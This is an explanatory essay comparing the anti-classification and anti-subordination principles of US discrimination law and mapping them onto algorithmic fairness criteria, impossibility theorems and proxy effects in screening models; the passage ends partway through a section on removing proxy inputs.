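# Anti-classification or anti-subordination: which equality principle should a fair AI system follow?

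## What are the two principles, and why do they conflict?

Anti-classification and anti-subordination are two answers to the question of what discrimination law forbids. Under the anti-classification principle, a decision must not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age, disability or religion, whatever the purpose. Under the anti-subordination principle, the law should oppose practices that create or maintain a group's lower social standing, and decision-makers may consider group membership in order to undo it. American constitutional lawyers developed both principles in disputes over school segregation and university admissions. Anyone who builds an AI system to sort people now faces the same choice, and has to write it into the code before the system is used.

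Suppose an employer receives more applications than its staff can read and builds a model to screen them. The applicants come from two groups, A and B. For generations, firms in the region hired from group A and kept group B out of skilled work, and group B's children went to worse schools. The employer trains the model on the records of past employees to predict from an application how well a person would do the job, and it interviews the highest scorers.

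The employer can tell its engineers to ignore group membership, which means leaving it out of the data, finding the best predictor and accepting the resulting list. Or it can tell them to reduce the exclusion of group B. To do that, they have to look at group membership at some point, at least to count how many people from each group a model selects and to prefer a model that selects more of group B.

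One model can sometimes satisfy both instructions. If the employer has been requiring a university degree for warehouse work, dropping the requirement helps group B without lowering the quality of staff. The instructions conflict when the inputs that disadvantage group B also predict performance. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model never receives race but learns that people who shop at certain retailers or live in certain census tracts default more often. Those facts are correlated with race because of segregation and unequal inherited wealth. Such inputs are proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected characteristic. In the employer's model, the proxies would include schools, career gaps and postcodes. A blind model, one that does not receive the protected characteristic, then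 perpetuates group B's exclusion to an extent that depends on how much the groups differ in the inputs. Once the engineers have the best predictor, they can reduce this effect only by changing the model because of its effect on a group, which the first instruction forbids.

Banks and colleagues observe that in the civil rights era, barriers to employment tended to produce bad hiring as well as exclusion, so removing them improved both accuracy and fairness. But a model that picks up on real inequalities can become more accurate while the gap between groups widens. The same essay distinguishes unequal results, and a model's reliance on proxies, from a person's decision to address them. Only that decision involves a person considering race. Strict anti-classification therefore prohibits the attempt to correct exclusion while permitting the exclusion itself.

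### Where the definitions come from

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted after the Civil War, forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". The phrase mentions neither race nor discrimination, so judges need an account of its purpose before they can apply it. The Yale law professor Owen Fiss called such an account a mediating principle. In "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976), he proposed the group-disadvantaging principle, which holds that a state law or practice is invalid if it aggravates or perpetuates "the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". Driver (2024) notes in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* that Fiss's article appeared two years after the Supreme Court avoided deciding its first case on racial preferences in university admissions, and two years before it decided one. Fiss wanted to stop judges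 from striking down such preferences in the name of colorblindness.

In his encyclopedia entry *Racial Discrimination*, Fiss later restated the disagreement using an employer's hiring test. On any view, an employer discriminates by falsifying the scores so that a white candidate beats a better Black one, or by choosing a hard verbal test for manual work in the hope of screening out Black applicants. In both cases race is the real criterion, and a court can say so without abandoning colorblindness. The hard case is an honest test of skills the job requires, which more Black applicants than white ones fail. The screening model is a larger-scale version of this case. One school of thought defines discrimination as a corrupt selection process, so it finds that the employer using the honest test has done nothing wrong. The other holds that the law aims to end caste, so it treats the test as equivalent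 to race unless the employer's need for it is compelling.

Ruth Colker extended the idea to sex discrimination in "Anti-Subordination Above All" (1986), which treats sex and race together. Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, credited Fiss with founding the tradition in legal scholarship. They wrote that, in this tradition, people cannot be equal citizens in a deeply stratified society, so the law should reform the institutions that keep some groups in a secondary position. Many later writers use the definition in Reva Siegel's "Equality Talk" (2004), under which it is wrong for the state to engage in "practices that enforce the inferior ...".

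The best statements of anti-classification are in judicial opinions, not in a founding article. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 1995 that the state must deal with each citizen as an individual, never as a representative of a race, an ethnicity or a faith. Chief Justice John Roberts put it more briefly in *SFFA v. Harvard*, the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, notes that the principle's supporters usually allow one exception, a race-based remedy for a specific, proven wrong.

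### The terms the law uses

In the United States, the rules for an employer depend heavily on whether it is a city or a company. The Equal Protection Clause limits the states, and the Supreme Court has held the federal government to the same rule, but private firms are governed by statutes instead. The main one for employers is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers businesses with at least fifteen employees. A city fire department must follow both the Constitution and Title VII, while a private company must follow Title VII and its state's laws. A private body that takes federal money is also covered by Title VI of the same Act, which the Supreme Court interprets as imposing the same rule on race as the Constitution.

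When a government classifies people, the justification courts require depends on the trait. Race, colour and national origin get strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. Sex gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important objective and a classification substantially related to it. Most other distinctions need only a rational basis. A city can therefore defend a programme for women more easily than one for the descendants of slaves, which is odd given the history behind the Fourteenth Amendment.

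In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate treatment closely fits the anti-classification principle, while disparate impact is the closest American law comes to anti-subordination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that unequal effects alone do not violate the Constitution, so a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Statutes, however, can prohibit unjustified unequal effects, as Title VII has since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Fiss found this division ironic because the statutes refer to decisions based on race, while the Constitution refers only to equal protection, which would more naturally support a test of effects.

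The Constitution can still affect private firms indirectly, because it limits what Congress may order them to do. In *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, Primus (2003) asked whether a statute that makes employers attend to racial results might itself violate equal protection. Primus concluded that Title VII did not, and that courts seemed unlikely to hold otherwise. By September 2026, Banks and colleagues were treating the same question as a serious threat to Title VII.

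European Union law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, which is an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The nearest counterparts in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. The boundaries and available defences differ, so a conclusion about one legal system does not carry over to the other.

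### The argument for ignoring groups

Supporters of anti-classification argue that individuals don't choose their race and that race has no bearing on whether they can do a job, so anyone turned away because of it has a grievance, whichever group they belong to. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a 1989 case about city building contracts that even well-meant quotas have individual victims. In the screening example, the victim is the group A applicant who would have had an interview under the original model but loses it under the adjusted one, despite having excluded nobody. Fiss partly agrees, accepting that a rejected white applicant can fairly complain of a criterion that has nothing to do with merit, but he says the applicant suffers no stigma because no one is calling white people inferior.

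If the state may favour some races over others, someone also has to decide which groups qualify, and for how long. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the first admissions case the Court decided on its merits, Justice Lewis Powell thought no court could do this in a principled way. The concepts of majority and minority, Powell wrote, "necessarily reflect temporary arrangements and political judgments", and most of the groups that make up the white majority could point to past discrimination against them. Scalia worried that a government that hands out benefits by race, even for a good reason, keeps alive the way of thinking that produced slavery.

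Anti-classification also seems easy to apply. A judge can ask whether race entered the decision without needing a theory of social hierarchy, and an engineer can delete the race column from the data.

Critics of anti-classification object that treating people equally when they start out unequal preserves the inequality. Siegel opens with Martin Luther King's 1964 version of this objection, that a man who enters a race three hundred years after another would have to perform an impossible feat to catch up. Liberal scholars often cite *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The Supreme Court found no violation because the city had closed the pools to Black and white residents alike. In Driver's terms, the majority applied a rigid anti-classification rule.

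*Palmer* is weaker evidence against anti-classification than its critics suppose. The city's motive was racial, so a version of anti-classification that also prohibits neutral rules adopted for racial motives would have prohibited its action. Fiss's honest test is a better example of the conflict between the principles, because the exclusion happens even though every motive is innocent.

Scalia's reply also applies to the honest test. He argued that identified victims of discrimination can claim a remedy, and that a programme for disadvantaged people as such will reach Black Americans in disproportionate numbers because discrimination has left so many of them disadvantaged. The employer could follow this advice by having the model give credit for good results at a poor school, whatever the applicant's group. How much that would help group B depends on how closely poverty is correlated with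 group membership.

It is also unclear whether the move stays within the principle. If the employer chose the credit to raise group B's numbers, then group membership indirectly affected the decision. Justice Samuel Alito argued in a 2024 dissent that a neutral school admissions policy can amount to intentional race discrimination when officials adopt it to change the racial mix. Banks and colleagues note that the Court has not adopted that view. If it did, Scalia's reply would cover only programmes designed without any thought of race, which are rare.

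### The argument for attending to them

The argument for anti-subordination is historical. Congress and the states wrote the Fourteenth Amendment to make enslaved people citizens, and Fiss reads its purpose as eliminating caste. On that reading, it would be perverse to use the amendment against programmes meant to raise the position of the descendants of slaves. People were enslaved as members of a group, and a person's standing still depends largely on the standing of the group others identify them with. On this argument, a remedy designed only around individuals rests on a mistaken account of the injury.

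Anti-subordination also lets a court distinguish exclusion from inclusion. Justice John Paul Stevens complained in 1995 that colleagues who applied one standard to all racial classifications could not tell a "No Trespassing" sign from a welcome mat. A firm that marks down a subordinate group B and a firm that marks it up both use group membership, but only the first worsens the group's position. Because the principle concerns a group's position, it also covers neutral rules like the honest test, which anti-classification does not.

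Preferences for group B put some group A applicants at a disadvantage. Powell objected that such people are made "to bear the burdens of redressing grievances not of their making". Some defenders of preferences deny that this is unfair, because nobody has a moral right to be selected by test scores. More of them, according to Fiss, admit that it is unfair but accept it as a regrettable consequence of ending caste. Nagel took a position in between in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, arguing that justice does not require preferences, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust. On this view, an employer may choose to favor group B but is not obliged to.

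Driver, who supports affirmative action and deplores the *SFFA* decision, makes the more damaging objection that the principle's results depend on who applies it. His main example is *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. Writing for the Court, Justice Henry Billings Brown did not deny that the law classified by race, but he argued that the Fourteenth Amendment forbids laws that imply a race's legal inferiority, rather than racial classification itself. He cited an earlier case about all-white juries as an example. He then declared that separate carriages implied no inferiority, and that if Black passengers felt a stigma, this was because their race "chooses to put that construction upon it". This is an anti-subordination argument in form, and Driver finds another in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the wartime case on the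 removal of Japanese Americans.

The same flexibility appears in arguments over preferences. Thomas has long argued that preferences stamp minorities with a badge of inferiority, and Justice William O. Douglas said much the same in 1974. The critics are not all conservatives. Derrick Bell, a founder of critical race theory, wrote in 1979 that admissions preferences wrap minority applicants in a "cloud of suspected incompetency". If that is right, the employer that adjusts its model to help group B may be subordinating that group.

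Fiss answered briefly in 1976 that a policy would be invalid if it really did lower the status of Black people, but that hardly anyone believes preferential admissions do. The encyclopedia entry adds that a preference rests on the wrongs a group has suffered and implies nothing about innate ability. Driver complains, with some justice, that later scholars in this tradition mostly dropped the subject. These scholars do have a partial defense on *Plessy*. The opinion rests on the false factual claim that segregation did not degrade anyone. A principle that depends on facts will give wrong results when judges get the facts wrong or pretend to, but this does not show that the facts are irrelevant. Still, that dependence is a real disadvantage, because a judge applying a flat ban on racial classification would have struck down the Louisiana law without inquiring into its social meaning.

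An employer can count how many people from group B reach the interview stage, but it is much harder to find out whether an adjustment in the group's favour raises its standing or strengthens prejudice against it.

### How far the two are rivals

For the first twenty years after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), hardly anyone needed to choose between the two principles. Either one supports the decision to end legal segregation in public schools, because separate schools both sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. Thomas reads *Brown* as an anti-classification decision, resting on the simple truth that government may not discriminate by race, with no need for evidence from psychology. Scholars who favor the anti-subordination reading point to the opinion's best-known passage, which says that separating children by race generates "a feeling of inferiority as to their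 status in the community". Siegel observes that *Brown* does not discuss classifications at all. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), which struck down bans on interracial marriage, drew on both principles. It presumed racial classifications invalid and also condemned the law as a means of maintaining white supremacy.

Bruce Ackerman has offered another reading of *Brown*, based on an "anti-humiliation" principle that he tries to keep distinct from anti-subordination, as Smith explains in *Ackerman's Civil Rights Revolution and Modern American Racial Politics*. Even the source of the colorblind slogan is disputed. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in his *Plessy* dissent that the Constitution is color-blind, just after a sentence denying that the country has any caste. *The Prejudice of Caste* argues that conservatives have obscured the passage's anti-subordination meaning by quoting the color-blind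 sentence without the one before it.

According to Siegel, the two principles split in the 1970s, when civil rights lawyers challenged neutral rules with unequal effects before the Court and white applicants challenged racial preferences. *Brown* had presented neither kind of case, and the two principles give opposite answers to both. The screening model raises both issues, because the blind version is a neutral rule with unequal effects and the adjusted version resembles a preference.

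Balkin and Siegel, however, doubt that the principles are this separate. A ban on racial classification doesn't specify which uses of race count as classification, so someone has to decide. They argue that courts have done so partly by asking, often without saying so, whether a practice harms a group's status. In the 1960s, for example, according to Siegel's later article, it was generally accepted that school districts could take race into account to integrate their schools, and lawyers did not regard this as a "racial classification" in the constitutional sense. The same practice was later labeled one. Police also rely openly on race when they search for suspects, yet Siegel had to propose constitutional limits on this as a new development.

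If they are right, anti-classification's advantage in ease of application is much smaller, especially for AI. Counting a model's selections by group, choosing between two models based on that count, and reweighting the training data all involve group membership. It is unclear which of these count as classification, and legal scholars already disagree about reweighting.

Disparate impact law can also be understood in two ways. Primus distinguishes seeing it as a way to expose present-day discriminators who hide their motives, which fits anti-classification, from seeing it as a response to hierarchy inherited from the past. Judges are more likely to uphold the doctrine on the first understanding. Primus warns against adopting that understanding for this reason, because the law would lose one of its few remaining reminders that past discrimination still shapes who gets what. If the doctrine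 serves only to expose hidden motives, the employer who has none is not liable for a screening model's lopsided results.

Siegel argued in 2011 that the two-sided picture had never described the Justices who decided the cases. Powell, Sandra Day O'Connor and Anthony Kennedy voted at different times to permit race-conscious measures and to restrict them. Siegel attributes this to a concern for social cohesion rather than indecision. In this account, the Justices saw that shutting some groups out of society breeds estrangement, and that heavy-handed racial remedies breed resentment, which O'Connor feared would "balkanize us into competing racial factions". Siegel calls this view antibalkanization. It allows government to pursue integration as long as its methods do not make race needlessly conspicuous.

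Siegel's test case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that almost no minority candidates had qualified, and threw out the results. Kennedy's majority opinion held that this was disparate treatment. If *Ricci* is read as a colorblindness decision, it casts doubt on any attempt to choose a selection method with its racial effects in mind. On Siegel's narrower reading, the city was wrong to discard a test after people had taken it, for publicly announced racial reasons, but it could have looked beforehand for an exam with a smaller disparity. For the screening model, this reading would favour an employer who compares possible models before anyone applies over one who reorders the list after seeing who is on it.

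Siegel leaves open whether cohesion is an idea of equality at all or only a limit on how governments may pursue it. The view has also lost its supporters on the Court, since Powell, O'Connor and Kennedy have all left. In mid-2026, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" in an unsigned order in a voting case. Banks and colleagues identify this as the first time a majority had done so.

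## Which fairness criteria correspond to each principle?

A program cannot check either principle directly, so computer scientists have proposed many conditions that it can check, called fairness criteria or fairness metrics. One of these, blindness, comes close to anti-classification. None of the standard criteria expresses anti-subordination, and those that compare results between groups fit neither principle well.

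### The criteria defined

For the screening model, let G be an applicant's group (A or B) and X everything else the model receives. Y is 1 if the applicant would succeed in the job and 0 if not. D is 1 if the employer selects the applicant for interview and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability of selection for someone in group A, which is the share of group A that the employer selects.

A model is blind if changing the group and nothing else never changes the decision. Writing d(x, g) for the decision on an applicant from group g with inputs x, blindness requires

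d(x, A) = d(x, B) for every x.

Two applicants with identical files get the same answer.

Equal selection rates require

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The employer interviews the same share of each group. Y does not appear in the formula, so a lottery would satisfy it.

Equal error rates require two equalities:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

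People who would do the job well get interviews at the same rate in each group. The rate of mistaken interviews among people who would not do it well is also the same across groups.

Equal precision swaps the places of Y and D:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Predictive parity requires that, among the people the employer interviews, the same share of each group would succeed. This differs from equal error rates, and the two criteria matter to different people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn 2022) points out that a qualified applicant may care most about the chance of getting the job, while a firm may care most about the chance that the person it hires is qualified.

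Calibration applies to a model's scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. If S is the score, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every s.

Applicants with a score of 7 succeed equally often whichever group they come from. This doesn't guarantee equal precision, because selected applicants from one group may score just above the cutoff while those from the other score far above it.

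Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, has no groups in it. If p(i) is the chance that the model selects applicant i, the criterion requires

|p(i) − p(j)| ≤ dist(i, j) for every pair of applicants,

where dist measures how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job. Similar people get similar chances. Someone has to supply the measure, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that the original proposal did not say what makes two people similar. The choice of measure can settle the whole dispute. An employer who compares raw grades gets one result, and an employer who treats a middling grade from a bad school as equal to a high grade from a good one gets another.

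Counterfactual fairness, from a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner and colleagues, asks what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to the other group:

E[D(g′) | X = x, G = g] = E[D | X = x, G = g].

Here D(g′) is the decision the same person would have received as a member of group g′, and E is the average over people with the same file. Blindness changes the group label and holds the file fixed. Counterfactual fairness also changes whatever else would have differed because of group membership, such as the applicant's school and test scores. Changing a person's race is hard to define, so some researchers study a narrower question, such as what happens when they change the name on a job application.

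### The screening example in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each group, and that 500 in group A and 300 in group B would succeed. The employer sets a cutoff for group A that selects 400 people who would succeed and 100 who would not. It then chooses a cutoff for group B to satisfy one of the criteria.

| | Selected who would succeed | Selected who would not | Selection rate | Share of suitable applicants selected | Share of unsuitable applicants selected | Precision |
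|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 240 | 140 | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Group B, equal precision | 180 | 45 | 22.5% | 60% | 6% | 80% |
| Group B, equal selection | 270 | 230 | 50% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

The employer could interview 225, 380 or 500 of the same thousand people and describe each list as fair. Under equal precision, a suitable applicant has a 60% chance of an interview in group B and an 80% chance in group A. Under equal selection, the chances are 90% in group B and 80% in group A. Equal error rates give suitable applicants in both groups the same chance, but group B's selection rate is then 0.76 times group A's. This is just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats lower ratios as evidence of adverse impact. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) argue in *Bridging Research Gaps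 Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that machine-learning researchers have given this rule too much weight.

Moving from equal precision to equal error rates adds 155 applicants from group B, of whom 60 would succeed and 95 would not. Moving on to equal selection adds another 120, of whom 30 would succeed and 90 would not.

These figures are invented. With real data, one cutoff for group B would rarely give both 80% and 20%, because equal error rates impose two conditions and a cutoff is only one number. One published method for equalising error rates therefore makes some decisions at random. The example also assumes that the employer can interview any number of people. If the number of interviews were fixed, each extra place for group B would come from group A, and group A's cutoff would have to rise.

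To achieve each of these three results, the employer generally has to use different cutoffs for the two groups. With one cutoff for everyone, the groups would normally differ in selection rate, error rates and precision. Meeting a criterion of equality between groups therefore usually requires the employer to consider which group an applicant belongs to.

### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

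The clash between the second and third rows of the table is not an accident of the numbers. Let p be the share of a group who would succeed, t the share of those people whom the employer selects, and f the share of the others whom it selects by mistake. Out of the whole group, the employer selects a fraction pt who would succeed and a fraction (1 − p)f who would not. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success among the people it selects:

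odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f].

Precision is these odds written as a percentage. Equal error rates make t and f, and therefore the second bracket, the same in both groups. The first bracket depends only on the share of the group who would succeed, so if that share differs between the groups, precision must differ too. In the example, t/f is 4. Group A starts at even odds and ends at 4 to 1, which is 80%. Group B starts at 3 to 7 and ends at 12 to 7, which is 63%.

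The argument fails if f is zero, because precision is then 100% in both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published the result in 2017, and Patty and Penn state its exceptions as equal success rates or no false positives. If the employer also wants the people it rejects to have the same success rate in each group, then by the same algebra the model must also miss no suitable applicant, which means it must predict perfectly.

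Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a version for scores in 2016. Suppose the scores are probabilities, and of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% succeed in each group, and so on for every score. The average score in a group must then equal p. Let u be the average score of those who would succeed and v the average score of those who would not. It follows that

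pu + (1 − p)v = p, and so v / (1 − u) = p / (1 − p).

If u and v are the same in both groups, p must also be the same, unless u = 1 and v = 0, which again is perfect prediction.

Equal selection conflicts with equal error rates when groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate is f + p(t − f), where p is its base rate, t is its true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. If t and f match across groups but p does not, the selection rates match only when t equals f, which means the model is no better than random selection.

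These results explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants. The developers replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were correct, and because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, an imperfect tool could not have met both criteria. The mathematics does not determine which criterion to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the theorems mostly reveal conflicts among criteria that are flawed anyway.

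### Anti-classification and the reason for a decision

Researchers disagree about which criteria belong under anti-classification. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the term to mean blindness and treat equal error or selection rates as a separate family. In *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, Keswani and Celis put both under anti-classification. They argue that both rest on the same individualist idea, that decisions and results should be independent of group membership and reflect only a person's merits. They therefore conclude that most work on fair machine learning follows anti-classification, and Chien and colleagues describe the field the same way.

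The narrower usage is closer to what lawyers mean. An employer that sets a lower cutoff for group B to equalise selection rates treats applicants with the same score differently because of their group. Thomas and Roberts would call that discrimination, whatever its effect on the selection rates. But Keswani and Celis are right that equality between groups is not enough for anti-subordination either.

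Testing for anti-classification by results is unreliable because the principle concerns the reason for a decision, and different reasons can produce the same totals. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) gives the example of a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence. Prosecutors in the same town bring weak cases against Black people but charge white people only when the evidence is strong. Many Black defendants are therefore innocent, and even this jury acquits most of them. The two biases can cancel out, so that innocent defendants of both races are wrongly convicted at the same rate, even though any Black defendant has a worse chance of acquittal than a white defendant facing the same evidence.

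Error rates can also differ between groups when everyone is judged by the same standards. Di Bello and colleagues borrow an example in which a professor marks two sections of a class by identical standards, and one section happens to contain more excellent papers. The error rates differ, but no student would have received a different mark in the other section. The example is deliberately artificial, since moving a student to another section changes nothing else about the student, whereas a person of another race would probably have had a different life. It shows that unequal error rates are not enough evidence of different treatment, but it doesn't show that they are harmless when the groups are races.

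Blindness is a better fit because it restricts what the decision may depend on, but it does not reveal motive either. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black borrowers. Black applicants live mostly in postcodes with high default rates, and within each postcode the two races default equally often. The bank scores people by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its model is blind and its scores are calibrated, yet it refuses creditworthy Black applicants, as the bank intended. The bank is using postcode as a proxy for race, and it loses profitable customers by doing so.

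*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the much-revised journal version of the 2018 paper, traces both blindness and counterfactual fairness to the legal idea of disparate treatment. In practice the two can require opposite things, even though counterfactual fairness looks like a stricter form of blindness. Suppose that belonging to group B lowers everyone's test score by exactly ten points, because of worse schooling. A counterfactually fair employer could then set group B's cutoff ten points lower, which a blind model cannot do. If the effect varies from person to person, as it surely would, counterfactual fairness can become far more restrictive. In the paper's college admissions example, the only policies that satisfy it give every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of preparation.

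### Anti-subordination and the missing history

The formulas for equal selection, equal error rates, equal precision and calibration stay the same when groups A and B are swapped. Anti-subordination does not treat the groups as interchangeable, because a court applying it has to know which group is disadvantaged and how it became so. The formulas do not include group B's exclusion from skilled work. If group B came to have the higher selection rate, the equal selection rule would require the employer to lower it or raise group A's.

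Most of the criteria also take the recorded outcomes as given. The employer knows who "would succeed" only from the records of past employees, and if supervisors marked down people from group B, the figure of 300 is too low. If the true figure were 500, as in group A, the employer could select 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable applicants from each group and satisfy all three equalities at once. Equal error rates, equal precision and calibration all depend on the recorded outcome, Y, so they carry over any bias in it. Equal selection doesn't depend on Y, a difference that Sandra Wachter and colleagues have used to sort metrics for EU law. It is therefore the most attractive metric to people who think the records are a product of exclusion, though people who trust the records will think it sacrifices the most accuracy.

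Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem label bias, and their main example is arrest data. Police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates Black defendants' risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting an outcome less open to this distortion, such as arrest for a violent crime. Keswani and Celis add that the same flaw affects claims that fairness reduces accuracy, because a model that departs from biased test data may be more accurate than it appears.

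Even equal selection rates may not satisfy anti-subordination. Keswani and Celis cite their earlier work on applicants who respond to a model by trying to improve their files, for example by raising a credit score. The same improvement is often harder for members of a minority group. Keswani and Celis found that a model with equal selection rates still left minority applicants with a greater burden, and that selecting the minority at a higher rate than the majority could equalize the burden. An employer following this finding would select more than half of group B, a higher share than in the last row of the table.

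No formula specifies how far anti-subordination requires a system to go. Keswani and Celis define a policy as satisfying anti-subordination if it does not subordinate any group and does not prolong existing subordination. Whether a policy meets this definition depends on its effects on a whole society over time, which they accept that nobody can fully predict. They recommend modeling the later effects of a decision, setting targets for representation in light of past exclusion, and auditing what happens afterwards. They write that how to satisfy the principle completely remains an open problem.

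### How a metric can harm the group it should help

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue against metrics with a medical example, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). If doctors test everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they test 81% of Asian patients and 69% of white patients. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients whose risk justifies a test would then go untested, and some white patients would have an unnecessary blood test.

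Leaving race or sex out of a model does similar damage. Asian patients have more diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. A nominal risk threshold of 1.5% is then effectively 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. COMPAS scores have the same problem because they ignore sex. In Broward County, about 55% of women and 65% of men with a score of seven reoffended, so a judge who relies on the score holds women to a stricter standard than men.

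Developers can also equalise error rates by making a model worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for defendants in Broward County and gradually discarded information about the Black defendants until both races had the same false positive rate. By that point the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than chance, so a court using them would choose which Black defendants to detain almost at random.

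In lending, a fairness metric can directly harm the people it is meant to help. Keswani and Celis describe a 2018 study in which Lydia Liu and colleagues consider a bank that equalises approval rates between groups. The bank may do this by lending to minority applicants who are likely to default. When they default, their credit scores fall, which can lower the group's average score.

These examples do not all apply to hiring. A patient gains nothing from an unnecessary test, and a borrower who defaults is worse off than one who never borrowed. An applicant from group B who gets an interview despite a low prediction loses very little, and may do better than predicted. The diabetes example also involves no competition, since doctors can test everyone who needs it. In the applicant-screening example, places may be limited, in which case the two groups' interests conflict.

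Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied competition by simulating one million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. They tested five criteria based on causation, including counterfactual fairness. In every case the college could drop the criterion and admit a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. They then proved that several criteria, including equal error rates, have this defect for almost every possible population of applicants. The proof does not cover equal selection rates. With two groups, the number of places and the equal selection rule together determine both groups' cutoffs, and the result can still be one of the best available compromises between preparation and diversity. The objection is therefore weakest against equal selection rates, the criterion closest to what supporters of anti-subordination want.

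The paper proposes dropping the formal criteria and weighing the consequences openly. A college would decide how much student preparation it would give up for a given gain in diversity, then set a cutoff for each group accordingly. Since the *SFFA* decision, US colleges may not do this with race. The paper concedes that blindness may be justified despite its drawbacks where the law requires it or where people would distrust a model that used race, and that the drawbacks are sometimes small.

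Keswani and Celis argue that a system that leaves a group's position unchanged has failed, even if it makes good use of the available places, and that in some fields developers should not build the model at all. Their example is predictive policing, in which software trained on past police records forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it. Equalizing error rates does not address how the police collected those records, but it lets a developer advertise the tool as unbiased, as happened with Patternizr, which the New York City police use.

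## Can a model be made blind to a protected characteristic?

Deleting a protected characteristic from the data may not make a model blind to it, because the remaining data usually carries some information about group membership, and training adjusts the model to use whatever improves its predictions. Researchers have compared four designs: dropping the characteristic, dropping its proxies as well, using the characteristic in training but not at decision time, and using it to measure and remove its influence on the other inputs.

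### How a model recovers a deleted characteristic

A file with hundreds of inputs can reveal most people's group even if no single input does. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that five facts in job applications, such as a certain postcode or a career gap, are each twice as common in group B and occur independently within each group. Each fact alone is weak evidence, since a third of the people it describes belong to group A. But the odds multiply, so someone with all five is 32 times as likely to come from group B as from group A, a probability of 97%. Deleting one of the five leaves odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

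Training sets the weights on a model's inputs so that its predictions fit past outcomes. It doesn't aim to guess anyone's group, but group information enters when it improves the fit. Yang and Dobbie (2020) illustrate this in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* with an invented example of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, in which a model predicts who will miss a court date. Forty of the Black defendants and fifteen of the white ones have a criminal record. When the model uses both race and record, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. When race is removed, a record adds 70.7 points.

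The extra weight comes from the link between records and race. Of the 55 people with a record, 73% are Black, compared with 22% of the 45 people without one. Multiplying that difference by the 33.0-point effect of race gives the increase, apart from rounding. For a linear model with one other input, the rule is

weight without race = b + c × a,

where b is the input's weight when the model also receives race, c is the effect of race, and a is the difference in the share of Black people between those with a record and those without. Yang and Dobbie call the product c × a a proxy effect. It disappears only if race adds nothing to the prediction or if the input is unrelated to race.

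Proxy effects also change the scores of people who are unusual for their group. With race in the model, a white defendant with a record has a predicted risk of 58%. Without race, that risk rises to 82%, because most people with records in the example are Black and the weight on a record now includes part of the effect of race. The predicted risk for a Black defendant with no record falls from 37% to 11%. On average, the blind model still predicts a much higher risk for Black defendants (67%) than for white defendants (32%).

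### Deleting the proxies as well

Many designers of criminal justice software have also removed inputs correlated with race. The US Parole Commission, for example, dropped employment, education and residence from its risk score for this reason. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight widely used tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight left out race and several left out education or employment, but all kept past criminal history. They found no principle behind these choices.

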